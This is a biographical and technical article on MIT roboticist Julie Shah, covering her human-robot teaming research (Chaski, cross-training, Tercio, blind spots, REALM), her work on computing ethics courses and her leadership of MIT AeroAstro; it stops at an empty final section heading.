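# Julie Shah: founder of MIT's Interactive Robotics Group and head of its aerospace department

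## Education, doctoral research and the year at Boeing

Julie Shah is an aerospace engineer and artificial intelligence researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who designs robots to work with people. She has headed MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AeroAstro) since May 2024. She holds the H.N. Slater professorship there and directs the Interactive Robotics Group, which she founded in 2011. Shah studies human-robot teaming, in which people and robots share a task and adjust to each other's actions and timing.

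### Degrees and dates

Shah earned her bachelor's degree in 2004, her master's in 2006 and her doctorate in 2011, all at MIT, according to MIT AeroAstro. Her focus changed with each degree. In a podcast interview, MINDWORKS's *Human-Robot Collaboration with Julie Shah and Laura Majors*, she recalled arriving with the hope of working for NASA and first studying control theory, the mathematics behind an aircraft's autopilot. But an autopilot has to fit the pilot "like a puzzle piece", as Shah put it, and this led her to human factors engineering, the study of how to design machines around the people who use them. In her doctorate, she turned from keeping a machine steady to having it plan and schedule whole tasks.

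Shah was already studying teams of humans and robots in her master's thesis, written under the name Julie Ann Arnold with Jeffrey Hoffman and Joseph Saleh as advisers (Arnold, 2006). She looked for a common way to describe teams exploring the Moon or Mars, and for measures that would let mission planners compare them. She tried out the measures on a system of several humans and robots developed at NASA. She then published a journal article under her present name with Saleh and Hoffman, *Review and Synthesis of Considerations in Architecting Heterogeneous Teams* (Shah, Saleh and Hoffman, 2007).

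Brian Williams supervised Shah's doctoral thesis, *Fluid Coordination of Human-Robot Teams* (2011), which Shah describes in the acknowledgments as work in "a field new to me". Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab sat on the committee and lent the robot for the experiments. Shah took Breazeal's course on human-robot interaction just as the thesis work began, and credits it with much of the work's direction. Boeing, where Shah later worked, paid for part of the research.

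MIT's own pages disagree about when Shah received her doctorate and what she did at Boeing. The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Julie Shah* dates the doctorate to 2010, while the thesis is dated February 2011. MIT News reported in August 2011 that Shah had spent the past year "consulting" for Boeing Research and Technology. MIT AeroAstro lists a postdoctoral fellowship from November 2010 to June 2011, and Gallagher (2024), in *Julie Shah named head of the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics*, also says she joined Boeing "as a postdoc". The department's version is the most specific and probably the right one. It gives a fellowship of eight months, roughly an academic year, followed by an assistant professorship at MIT from July 2011. It also suggests why the dates of the doctorate differ, since Shah had most likely finished the thesis by the autumn of 2010 and received the degree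 the following February.

### A schedule with a person in it

When Shah began the research, people mostly used robots as tools and told them what to do one step at a time. Shah gives the example of Penelope, a robot that passed instruments to surgeons. Unlike human assistants, Penelope never tired of watching an operation, but the surgeon had to ask for every instrument, which was more work than operating with a good human assistant.

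To study what a good human assistant does, Shah and Breazeal ran an experiment in which teams of people built structures out of blocks, some of them under time pressure. They sorted the communication between teammates into explicit, such as an order to bring something now, and implicit, such as pointing at an object the team would need. Teammates answered 99% of the explicit communications with their very next action, compared with 80% of the implicit ones. In the teams under time pressure, a larger share of implicit communication went with faster work (a correlation of 0.78); in the other teams the link was weaker (0.44). Shah suggests that orders slow people down because the person who gets one has to drop the current task, do the new one, and then pick up the old one again. The correlation alone can't establish this, since a team that is already working well may need fewer orders.

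Earlier studies of military, aviation and medical teams had similar findings. The best teams divided up tasks as they worked, told each other often when they started and finished them, and considered how their own actions would affect their teammates. Shah wanted a robot that could do the same. Such a robot has to meet deadlines, but a person controls part of the schedule and may take the next task, leave it, or work slowly. The robot has to respond before its partner is left waiting.

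### From the plan to the next action

The starting point is a temporal plan, a set of tasks with limits on when each may start and how much time may pass between them. Each task has two events, its start and its finish. If $X_i$ and $X_k$ are the times of two events, a limit has the form

$$a \le X_k - X_i \le b,$$

which means that the second event must come at least $a$ and at most $b$ after the first. A deadline for the whole job is a limit of the same kind, between the first event and the last.

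Time limits between events can imply other limits that nobody wrote down. In one of Shah's examples, B must come 2 to 5 seconds after A, C must come 10 to 13 seconds after B, and C must come exactly 15 seconds after A. If the minimum gap between B and C is raised from 10 seconds to 11, B must come within 4 seconds of A ($15 - 11 = 4$). The written limit still allows B to come 5 seconds after A, but that would leave only 10 seconds before C.

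A computer can find all of these hidden limits at once. It treats each event as a point and each limit as two arrows, one forward with length $b$ and one backward with length $-a$. The shortest route from one point to another then gives the tightest limit between those two events. If the arrows in any loop add up to less than zero, no schedule can satisfy the plan.

All this happens before work starts, in a step called compilation. In a compiled plan, any time inside an event's permitted window is a safe choice. Once the event has happened, the computer only has to adjust the windows of the events directly linked to it.

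During the work, a program called a dispatcher picks the next action. It finds the events whose predecessors have all happened and whose time windows include the present, then carries one out. It records the time, narrows the windows of neighboring events and repeats the process.

So far the robot has been free to choose any time within the limits, but working with a person can narrow its options. In a made-up example, a robot can deliver a part 2 to 4 minutes after the start, a worker needs 3 to 5 minutes to install it, and everything must be finished by minute 8. If the worker will hurry when necessary, the robot can deliver as late as minute 4, because the installation can be done in the remaining 4 minutes. If the robot can't control the worker's speed, it has to allow the full 5 minutes for installation and deliver between minutes 2 and 3 ($8 - 5 = 3$). If it delivered at minute 4, a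 slow worker might not finish until minute 9.

Shah treats the two cases as two styles of teamwork. Equal Partners each choose their own tasks, and Shah assumes they will pace themselves so that the plan succeeds. In Leader and Assistant teamwork, the person may take any time within the stated range, whatever the deadline, and the robot has to make the plan work. The leader can also reserve tasks, which the robot must leave alone until the leader has clearly passed them up. As a result, the robot may stand idle while the leader decides.

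### Chaski

Shah built Chaski to run such plans. Its input is a shared plan that lists the tasks, the deadlines, who can do each task and how long each takes. Chaski does not assign tasks in advance, which makes the computation demanding. Every way of dividing and ordering the tasks is a separate plan with its own implicit limits, and in the worst case the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of choices. An earlier method, by Tsamardinos and Pollack, compiled every workable version and updated them all side by side, which could take a robot tens of seconds on plans of moderate size.

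Shah stored what the versions have in common once, as a loosened plan, and recorded only how each version differs from it. For example, two spacewalk jobs have a joint deadline of 15 minutes, and either job would take the astronaut 5 to 8 minutes or the robot 7 to 10. The loosened plan allows 5 to 10 minutes for each job. If the robot does both, it must finish the first by minute 8 to leave at least 7 minutes for the second, and Chaski stores that one change. If the astronaut is the leader and does both, the jobs could take 16 minutes, so Chaski rules out that division and the robot takes one of them. In this small case, the compact form needs 25 limits instead of the 52 needed for separate plans.

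The storage saving grows with the size of the plan, and speed matters as much as storage. In tests, Chaski responded within 250 milliseconds, about a human reaction time, on 89% of moderately sized plans, compared with 24% for the earlier method.

Many choices can meet the deadline, and Chaski favors those that keep the person's idle time low, a common measure of how well a team works. Shah describes a plan in which the robot has three jobs and the person has two, neither of which can start until the robot has finished one particular job. If the robot does that job last, the person waits 15 minutes. If it does that job first and orders the other two well, the person waits 5. Chaski counts only the person's idle time, on the reasoning that a robot doesn't get bored or lose attention.

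### The trial with Nexi

Shah's thesis and a conference paper, *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011), both describe a test of this work with people. Sixteen people from MIT and the Boston area each worked with Nexi, a wheeled, two-armed robot about four feet tall, to build three structures out of blocks as fast as possible. Only the human could assemble the structures, but either partner could fetch the six bags of parts from the floor. The human could fetch at most one bag between structures, so the robot had to bring at least three.

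The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups of eight. In one group, the person told Nexi which bag to bring each time, and Nexi did nothing else. In the other, Chaski chose Nexi's tasks, using the Equal Partners style. People in both groups read from a script to announce when they started and finished each step. Every team did the job twice. Two analysts then measured idle time from video, counting the seconds in which the participant watched the robot without handling building materials.

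| Average per team | Robot on command | Robot run by Chaski |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time, first run | 45 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Human idle time, second run | 43 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time to finish, first run | 15.4 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| Time to finish, second run | 12.1 minutes | 11.2 minutes |

Over both runs, idle time fell 85%, from 44 seconds to 6, a statistically significant difference. The difference in finishing time was not significant, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the small number of participants and the wide spread in their times. The first group also took nearly 14 minutes on average, and 44 seconds is only about 5% of that, so even eliminating all the waiting would have had an effect on finishing time that was hard to detect with eight teams per group.

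People who worked with Chaski also agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy. I would give that result little or no weight without the comments.

It was the only one of 17 questionnaire statements on which the groups differed, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in 17 tests. But the written comments were consistent with this difference. One participant who had to give orders thought Nexi should have been able to work out which materials came next, and one who worked with Chaski was glad not to have to ask.

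The robot in the first group waited for orders, so the trial shows the value of a robot that takes the initiative, but not how much of the gain came from Chaski's fast replanning of who does what. A robot that fetched the bags in a sensible fixed order might have done nearly as well. The trial also left out the harder Leader and Assistant style, and its conditions were easy for the robot. People spoke in set phrases, and they could not change their minds halfway through a task because Chaski could not yet replan when they did.

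### What the factories added

At Boeing, according to MIT News, Shah helped develop platforms for teams of people and robots to build planes at a reasonable cost. Her thesis had dealt with timing, and Chaski's plans recorded who would do a task and when, but not where a robot's arm would be during the task. When she returned to MIT that summer, Shah said she wanted to account for space as well, because a robot arm moving close to a person "changes the problem a bit". She also wanted robots to respond quickly to the people around them, for safety as well as efficiency.

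Time also mattered more in factory work. Nexi needed 65 to 120 seconds to fetch a bag that a person could fetch in 15 to 30, and at that pace a lost second hardly matters. Shah told MINDWORKS that on a car assembly line, half a second can determine whether a robot is worth buying. She recalled a conference paper in which people walking past a robot took a long detour around it when it turned its head camera to follow them. In a factory, that detour would delay a worker by a second or two, even if the robot did its own task on schedule.

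## The Interactive Robotics Group and its main experiments

Shah founded the Interactive Robotics Group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) in 2011, when she joined the faculty. The group wrote algorithms for robots that work beside people. According to MIT News, the intended uses included building planes, exploring space and helping in operating rooms. The group grew out of Chaski, the planning system from Shah's thesis. Shah kept working with Boeing and began a collaboration with ABB Robotics, which wanted its two-armed concept robot, FRIDA, to assemble products safely next to people. In a later interview, MIT's *Building Human Capacity through Collaborative Robotics*, Shah described the aim as AI that helps machines work with people "to enhance rather than replace human capabilities".

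Many of the problems the group studied came from factories, but it ran the experiments below in laboratories, simulations and computer games.

### Trading places with a robot

Chaski's plans did not record how a particular person likes to work. Even in a simple job where a person places screws and a robot drills them, some people want to place every screw first, while others want the robot to drill each one before they place the next. Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of Shah's doctoral students, took an idea from cross-training, a way of training human teams in which teammates swap jobs so that each learns what the other needs.

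Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, represented the shared job as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results. It has a set of states (here, which screws are in place and which ones the robot has drilled), a set of robot actions and two tables. The table $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that the work will move from state $s$ to state $s'$ after the robot takes action $a$. The uncertainty in this job comes from the person, so $T$ is in effect a forecast of what the person will do. The table $R(s,a)$ gives a reward for each action in each state. A computer can use the two tables to calculate the robot's policy, which specifies the action in each state that leads to the highest expected total reward.

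A round of cross-training changes both tables. The person places screws while the robot drills, and the program updates $T$ by counting what the person did. Then they trade jobs. The person drills in the order they would like the robot to follow, and the program raises the reward of every action they take:

$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + r.$$

The computer recalculates the policy, and the next round begins.

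Nikolaidis and Shah compared this with a standard method in which the person marks each of the robot's actions good, neutral or bad, and the robot learns from those marks. The robot can learn from a bad mark that drilling at that moment was a mistake, but not what it should have done instead.

The researchers recruited 36 people from MIT and randomly assigned each to one of the two methods. They asked each person how they preferred to do the job, then deliberately started the robot with a different policy. Participants trained with a virtual robot on a screen, then did the job with a real industrial robot called Abbie. After cross-training, the robot's policy matched 96% of the drilling actions that people wanted, compared with 75% after grading. People who had cross-trained also trusted Abbie more to do the right thing at the right time (3.8 out of 5, against 2.8).

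For the timing results, the researchers compared only the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one, because how long someone waits depends partly on how they choose to work. In the cross-training group, person and robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 in the grading group. The person waited an average of 7.2 seconds in the cross-training group and 10.2 in the grading group. The paper reports this as a 41% reduction in waiting, but these averages give a 29% reduction. The grading group waited 41% longer than the cross-training group.

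It isn't clear that the benefit came from trading places. A person who takes over the drilling shows the robot exactly what to do, which gives it much more information than a grade does. A third group that only demonstrated the drilling would have separated the two explanations. Cross-training sessions also ran slightly longer, and interruptions kept the researchers from measuring by how much.

In the 2013 trial, the robot's uncertainty about the next human action differed between people who stuck to one way of working and people who changed their minds. In *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) later discussed using such a measure to detect human errors during the work.

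### Tercio

Cross-training fits one robot to one person, but building an aircraft fuselage takes a crew, whose members get in each other's way. Shah and two of her graduate students, Matthew Gombolay and Ronald Wilcox, worked on a program that decides who does what, when and where. In *Fast Scheduling of Multi-Robot Teams with Temporospatial Constraints* (2013), they called it Tercio, after a Spanish military formation that combined different kinds of troops.

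Tercio starts from a temporal plan like Chaski's and adds the place on the factory floor where each task happens, along with the distance that robots must keep from each other. If tasks $i$ and $j$ are too close together, one has to end before the other starts:

$$t_j^{\text{start}} \ge t_i^{\text{end}} \quad \text{or} \quad t_i^{\text{start}} \ge t_j^{\text{end}}.$$

Each such pair doubles the number of combinations. Thirty pairs give $2^{30}$, or more than a billion, without counting the ways to assign tasks to robots, so an exact solver soon runs out of time.

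Tercio avoids most of this work by splitting the problem in two. A solver first assigns the tasks to spread the load evenly and limit the number of places where one robot's work meets another's, since two robots painting neighboring stripes may leave a gap. A faster program then puts the tasks in order. It borrows from methods for scheduling work on computer processors, treating each robot as a processor and each patch of floor as a piece of memory that only one processor can use at a time. The program moves through simulated time and starts tasks according to rules that favor robots with few available tasks, tasks that would otherwise keep another robot waiting, and tasks in crowded areas. The rules also favor tasks near the robot's current position, because a robot that often rushes across the floor distracts the people around it. Before starting a task, the program checks that doing so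 won't break a later deadline.

If the finished schedule takes longer than the user's limit, such as an eight-hour shift, Tercio rejects that assignment of tasks and tries another. The schedule it returns has flexible time windows, as Chaski's plans did.

The researchers tested Tercio on random problems designed to resemble the construction of a fuselage or wing. It scheduled 10 robots and 500 tasks in less than 20 seconds on average, while earlier methods had needed seconds or minutes for 5 robots and 50 tasks. Its schedules were usually within about 10% of the shortest possible. However, Gombolay and colleagues could check this only on problems of up to about a dozen tasks, the most the exact solver could handle, so it is unknown how close Tercio comes to the best schedule for 500 tasks. It may also fail to find a workable schedule when one exists, because the ordering program follows its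 priority rules instead of searching every alternative.

In a laboratory demonstration, two small robots worked on a mock fuselage until a person asked to inspect the left half. Tercio closed off that half and redivided the remaining work so that both robots stayed busy. Gombolay, Wilcox and Shah published a journal version of the work, *Fast Scheduling of Robot Teams Performing Tasks With Temporospatial Constraints*, in 2018.

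### Who should assign the work?

Workers and their supervisors may resent a fast scheduler that takes over decisions they used to make. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) expected people to be happiest when they shared the decision with the robot. Each of the 24 participants, whose average age was 27, worked with a robot and a member of the research team to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The people could fetch kits and build, but the robot could only fetch kits.

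Each participant worked under all three arrangements below, and the researchers varied the order to balance out the effect of practice. The robot used Tercio to sequence the tasks, regardless of who assigned them.

| Who assigned the tasks | Average time to assign | Average time to build |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
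| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |

The robot was faster on both counts, though most of the time savings came from planning. People were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned everything, and they did not favor the shared arrangement over full robot control on any survey question. Gombolay and colleagues conclude that people would rather belong to an efficient team than have a say in the schedule.

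That conclusion may be too broad. Participants who assigned the tasks had to write out a list by hand and were told to be quick, so they may have disliked the chore more than the authority. The study also found no significant link between how long people stood idle and which arrangement they liked, so it is harder to say what kind of efficiency they valued. Some participants disagreed with the majority. One wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others wanted the robot to assign tasks but let a person overrule it, an arrangement the study did not test.

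The participants were students and young professionals who had little reason to fear that a robot would take their jobs, and each spent only one 90-minute session with the team. Gombolay and colleagues wanted to repeat the study with manufacturing workers and to follow people for longer, since someone who takes orders from a robot every day for years may feel differently about it.

### Blind spots

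Tercio's users describe the tasks and limits in advance, but a robot that learns by trial and error relies on training that may leave out something important without anyone noticing. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually settles on a policy that earns a high total. The program makes many mistakes along the way, so engineers often train it in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm.

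Suppose a driving simulator has cars and trucks but no ambulances. The program learns to keep driving in ordinary traffic. On a real road, it can't represent the difference between a street with an ambulance and the same street without one, so it drives on in both cases. More practice in the same simulator won't help. Ramya Ramakrishnan of MIT worked on this problem with Shah and with Ece Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), their paper, defines a simulated state as a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the program.

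Take a simulated state that covers ten equally likely real situations, and suppose that the learned action is wrong in three of them. If a mistake costs 10 and a question to a human helper costs 1, acting without asking costs $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ on average. It is cheaper to ask. In general, with probability of error $p$, cost of a mistake $C$ and cost of a question $q$, asking pays if

$$pC > q.$$

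With these costs, the program should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If the action were wrong in one situation out of twenty, the state would still count as a blind spot, but the expected cost of a mistake would be 0.5, less than the cost of asking.

The program doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from a helper's feedback, which can mislead it in two ways. An action that the helper sees work in one real situation may be wrong in others that look the same to the program. Any number of acceptable actions therefore can't prove that a state is safe, although a single unacceptable one proves that it is a blind spot. In the example above, someone who watches five times will see no mistakes about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$).

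The other difficulty arises when the helper demonstrates the task instead of judging the program's actions. If the helper turns left where the program would have turned right, the program may have been wrong, or both turns may have been fine.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined the feedback with a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It first averages the labels for each state to guess which states are blind spots. It then uses those guesses to estimate how often the labels are misleading, reweights the labels accordingly, and repeats until the results stop changing. A second program learns to predict blind spots in states that the helper never saw. This can work only if blind spots are associated with something the program can observe. For instance, it may be unable to recognize an ambulance but still detect a vehicle's size or color. When the predicted probability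 passes a threshold, the program asks for help. The researchers set the threshold so that the predicted share of blind spots matched the share in the training data. They left fully weighing the consequences, as in the example above, to later work.

They tested the method on two simple video games, with a simulated helper. In their version of *Flappy Bird*, a bird has to fly between pipes. The training game rewarded flying high. In the "real" game, some pipes were copper and flying high near them was dangerous, but the program being trained could not tell copper from steel. The results below are for a lenient helper, which objects only to the more serious mistakes.

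| How the program learned when to ask | Average reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| It never asked | −316 | 0% |
| From corrections of its own play | −125 | 14% |
| From demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| From demonstrations, followed by a review of the differences | −373 | 5% |
| It always asked | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the program closed about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking while asking only about one time in seven, but it still lost a lot of points. With the review, it did worse than with no help. An expert flies low near copper pipes from the start, so the demonstrations never reached the dangerous heights. The program's early moves therefore passed the review, and the program flew up into danger without asking.

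Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues next dropped the assumption that the helper is always right. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (2019), both partners have blind spots. In a simulated highway test, the program had never encountered ambulances, and the "human", again a computer policy, drove badly near trucks. The researchers first looked for features that helped to predict the human's actions but that the program had learned to ignore, such as a nearby ambulance. If the two partners disagreed when one of these features was present, the researchers treated the case as a likely blind spot of the program. They attributed other disagreements to human error. Two models then estimated each partner's chance of being in a blind spot, and control went to the partner with the lower estimate.

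This did almost as well as the best possible rule for handing over control and much better than either partner alone. Choosing the right features was essential. Trees were green in the simulator and red in the real world, and when the researchers skipped this step, the system treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control. The method doesn't cover situations where both partners have a blind spot, and it needs observable features that correlate with the errors. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, presented the research as a way for engineers to make driverless vehicles and robots safer, but in both papers the researchers tested it only in games and simulations.

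### REALM and the work of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the group was working with robots that learn movements from large sets of examples. These robots often use a diffusion policy, a model that starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a series of movements. Running the model many times from the same position produces a range of possible movements, and their spread measures the robot's uncertainty. In *REALM* (2025), Hagenow and Shah used the pattern of that spread to decide whether the robot needs help and what kind to request.

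REALM stands for Real-Time Estimates of Assistance for Learned Models. It draws 50 samples of what the robot might do next and estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help. If the samples form two clear groups, such as movements toward two different bins, the person only has to choose one. If they differ mainly in one direction, such as the angle of a part, the person can correct that and leave the rest to the robot. If they are spread widely, the person may need to take over by remote control. The robot can also carry on alone. The value of each option $m$ is

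$$V(m) = \lambda_m \, \frac{h_{\max} - \bar h_m}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}},$$

where $\bar h_m$ is the average uncertainty left after that kind of help, and $h_{\max}$ and $h_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible values. The weight $\lambda_m$ is smaller for help that demands more of the person. In the trial with people, Hagenow and Shah set it to 1 for no help, 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for remote control.

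Suppose the robot must pick one of two bins, and the fraction in the formula is 0.5 without help, 0.95 after a choice by the person and 1 under remote control. The values are then 0.50, 0.91 and 0.86, so the robot asks the person to choose. If the samples were so scattered that a choice would raise the fraction only to 0.7, the value of a choice would fall to 0.67, and the robot would ask the person to take over by remote control.

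In a simulated navigation task where the researchers had set the type of uncertainty, REALM identified the right kind of help 81% to 87% of the time when that was corrections, remote control or no help, and every time when the person needed to choose. Ten people then used it in a laboratory to help a robot arm pick up a key-shaped part, fit it into a holder and drop it into the correct bin. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see where the part lay or which bin was right. Everyone finished the task with both REALM and a simpler system that always asked the person to take over. REALM needed significantly less time and input, and seven of the ten preferred it. The others liked having a single mode or more control.

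REALM depends on the robot being uncertain when it needs help. If there are several good ways around an obstacle, the samples may differ and the robot may ask for help unnecessarily. A more dangerous failure is for the robot to be confident when it is wrong, which is the same problem as blind spots. A driving policy that has never encountered an ambulance may produce 50 samples that all agree, and REALM would then not request help. Hagenow and Shah suggest that future versions could let the person step in when the robot is wrongly confident. They used only synthetic training data and compared REALM with only one other system.

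Hagenow, Shah and eight co-authors have since written a review, *Shared control/autonomy in human-robot interaction*, which also covers generative AI. It probably dates from 2026, because Virginia Tech, where co-author Dylan Losey works, lists it ahead of its 2025 papers.

Research on when a robot should ask for help has also begun to consider more than the robot's uncertainty. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that learns to predict how well it will manage alone and how much a person could help. In simulated exploration, this worked better than asking whenever a score crossed a fixed threshold. In a trial with a physical robot, it improved exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload. But people trusted the fixed threshold slightly more, probably because the robot then called them for obvious reasons, such as when it had stopped.

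## Promotion, honors and university leadership

Shah went from assistant professor to full professor in ten years. She was already an associate professor in June 2019, when MIT's School of Engineering announced tenure for her and 16 colleagues. MIT's *The tenured engineers of 2019* (2019) credits her with bringing models of human thinking into AI and with new kinds of human-machine teaming in factories, health care, transportation and defense.

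It is unclear when Shah's tenure took effect. The announcement names three members of AeroAstro: Shah, Kerri Cahoy and Sertac Karaman. But MIT's 2019–20 annual report, *Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics*, lists only Cahoy and Karaman among the promotions of July 1, 2019, so Shah's tenure may have started on another date. The 2020–21 report dates her promotion to full professor to July 1, 2021.

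### Honors

The first of Shah's main honors came in 2013, when MIT Technology Review, which the university owns, included her work on industrial human-robot collaboration in its list of 10 Breakthrough Technologies. A year later the magazine named her one of its 35 Innovators Under 35, in the visionaries category.

Also in 2014, the US National Science Foundation gave Shah a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty. According to MIT, it supported a project called "Human-aware Autonomy for Team-oriented Environments". Shah spent 2016–17 as a fellow at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study, which gives scholars and artists a year to work on their own projects.

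Shah received the 2018 Academic Early Career Award from the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The award recognized her contributions to human-robot collaboration and to putting research into practical use, according to *Julie Shah, PhD*, a profile by Lila Sciences, where she is Chief Robotics Officer. She has since been more guarded about practical use. In the interview with MIT, she recalled learning that workplaces used few robots in the ways her group had expected.

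The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) made Shah an associate fellow in 2017 and appointed her to its first advisory group on AI in January 2024. MIT's graduate students named her "Committed to Caring" in 2019 for her mentoring. Gallagher reports that by spring 2024 Shah was also editor-in-chief of the journal *Foundations and Trends in Robotics* and served on the executive council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

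Shah may have received further honors in 2025 and 2026. Lila Sciences and MIT Professional Education, which lists her as an instructor, both describe her as a department head in their profiles, so the profiles date from May 2024 or later. Neither profile includes a prize more recent than the IEEE award, but both are short lists of highlights and could easily omit one.

### Ethics in computing courses

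Shah's work on the ethics of computing began while MIT was planning the Schwarzman College of Computing. In the spring of 2019 she led a working group with Melissa Nobles, a political scientist who was then dean of humanities, arts and social sciences. Shah explained in MIT News' *The social implications and responsibilities of computing* that the group sought ways to make social and ethical questions part of the college's teaching, research and dealings with the outside world.

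That September, MIT appointed Shah and David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science, as associate deans to run Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), the program that came out of these discussions. Shah helped lead it until 2022.

Zimmerman (2020), in *A responsible path to computing advances*, described the early plans. Shah wanted students to learn that technology alone can't solve many problems and that people build values into their tools. Kaiser wanted undergraduate training to include "substantial, unavoidable moments" when students would have to think about these issues. They also planned a yearlong clinic where graduate students would work out the social and ethical implications of their own research, which they could then write about in their dissertations.

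SERC encouraged some new courses, but it also added material to the computing courses students were already taking, since an elective ethics course is easy to avoid. Kaiser described the method in *David Kaiser and Julie Shah on social and ethical responsibilities of computing* (MIT News, August 2021). Each semester, SERC brought together groups of 8 to 12 people from across MIT, including engineers, historians and political scientists. They discussed their shared interests and then wrote material that an instructor could add to a course, such as a new question for an existing assignment or a new final project. By that summer SERC had started five groups. Their subjects were active learning, AI and public policy, and computing and anti-racism.

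The largest example in the interview is MIT's introductory machine learning course. A team of graduate students from computer science, philosophy, and the history and anthropology of science redesigned all 12 weekly labs to bring out social and ethical questions. The course had 600 students that semester, and Shah estimated that the new labs had reached nearly 15% of MIT's undergraduates.

SERC borrowed its general approach from Harvard's Embedded Ethics program, which brings humanists and social scientists together with computer scientists. Shah told MIT that the aim was to build relationships between individual teachers, who might then share a course for a term or work together for years. The groups followed a format that MIT's Teaching and Learning Laboratory had used for its workshops.

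Shah and Kaiser chose to persuade instructors rather than give them orders, because it is hard to get professors to change a syllabus. This choice conflicts somewhat with Kaiser's hope for "unavoidable" moments, since a student whose instructors had no interest in SERC might never come across its material. Students in the machine learning course could hardly miss the new labs, which were part of the coursework. Putting the material into very large courses was a sensible response, and it probably reached more students than small electives would have.

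SERC also published short, peer-reviewed case studies for teachers to combine as they liked. Anyone can read them for free. A separate program paid students by the hour to work on SERC projects. Plans for work with the public were less definite. When the neighboring cities of Cambridge and Somerville were considering bans on facial recognition, Kaiser suggested bringing residents and MIT researchers together to discuss it. The model was a 1970s debate in which scientists, city officials and residents argued over research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) and ended up with rules that let the work continue.

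Gallagher says the curriculum that Shah helped to launch reaches more than 2,000 students a year, but it is unclear whether someone who takes two of the courses is counted twice. More importantly, neither Gallagher nor MIT News offers evidence of what the students learned. Kaiser had told Zimmerman that new collaborations between disciplines would be one measure of success, and the groups did produce them. Shah set a harder standard, hoping that students and faculty would "develop different habits of mind and action".

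Enrollment figures can't show whether that happened. A student can answer a lab question about bias to get the marks and forget it by the next term. A fair test would be to give the same flawed system to students from the old and new versions of a course some months after they finished, and compare the problems they notice.

### Head of AeroAstro

Shah became head of the department on May 1, 2024. She succeeded Steven Barrett, who had led it since May 2023, at first as interim head. When MIT announced the appointment, Anantha Chandrakasan, the dean of engineering, praised Shah's technical research and her work on the social, ethical and economic effects of AI, according to Gallagher.

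AeroAstro describes itself as the oldest aerospace program in the United States. In the fall of 2020 it had 38 faculty members, 176 undergraduates and 241 graduate students, and it had done $33.2 million of research in the previous fiscal year. The head reports on the department to MIT's president, as Shah did in the *Report to the President for year ended June 30, 2025* (2025).

MIT AeroAstro's *To Look Ahead, Look Up* (2026), a strategic plan for the next five to ten years, is the fullest account of where the department is going under Shah. She led the steering committee, which had nine other faculty members. The committee drew on dozens of interviews with people in industry, government and universities, and on advice from the Boston Consulting Group. The plan has eight priorities: four in research, two in education and two in the department's culture and leadership. AI comes first in both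 research and education. The other research priorities are aviation, satellites and long stays in space.

The first research priority is to make AeroAstro the leading institution for "certifiable, safety-critical AI in aerospace". Regulators approve an aircraft system only if its maker can show it is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers can trace what conventional flight software does back to written requirements and test it against them. A neural network learns from examples, so there may be no written rule to check. It may also have the kind of blind spots that Shah studied, and the stakes are much higher in an aircraft.

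The companies the committee interviewed expected AI to let small teams take on harder projects, but they were concerned about trust, safety, certification and security. The plan does not define certifiable AI or give a technical route to it. That is normal for a strategic plan, but this difficult work still has to be done.

The same priority includes human-AI teaming. The plan covers systems with a person "in the loop", who must act or give approval before the machine continues, and systems with a person "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Supervising takes less moment-to-moment effort, but it works only if the person notices problems in time. Air traffic control is one likely use. The plan describes a future in which piloted and autonomous aircraft share airspace and AI helps manage the traffic.

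One educational priority in the plan is to train "AI-native" engineers, who use AI throughout their studies and research but also learn its limits, check its output and keep their ability to think critically. Another is to have students design, build and test real hardware from their first days in the department. The plan treats these priorities separately, but they support each other, because students who have seen a part fail on a test stand have something to compare with an AI model's answer. The plan doesn't include a method for teaching students to check AI output or for testing whether they can.

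The department credits the plan to the entire faculty, and its older records support that, although the plan resembles Shah's research agenda on a larger scale. In 2019–20, years before Shah became head, AeroAstro was already looking for new professors who studied how humans and machines interact. Luca Carlone, a member of the steering committee, won a National Science Foundation award for research on certifiable perception, which concerns how far an autonomous machine can rely on what it senses. The plan's emphasis on certifiable AI may owe as much to colleagues like Carlone as to Shah.

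The plan is also the latest dated evidence that Shah is still head of the department. It is dated only by year, so it can't by itself confirm that she is still head in late 2026. The undated MIT Professional Education profile also lists her as head.

### Lila Sciences

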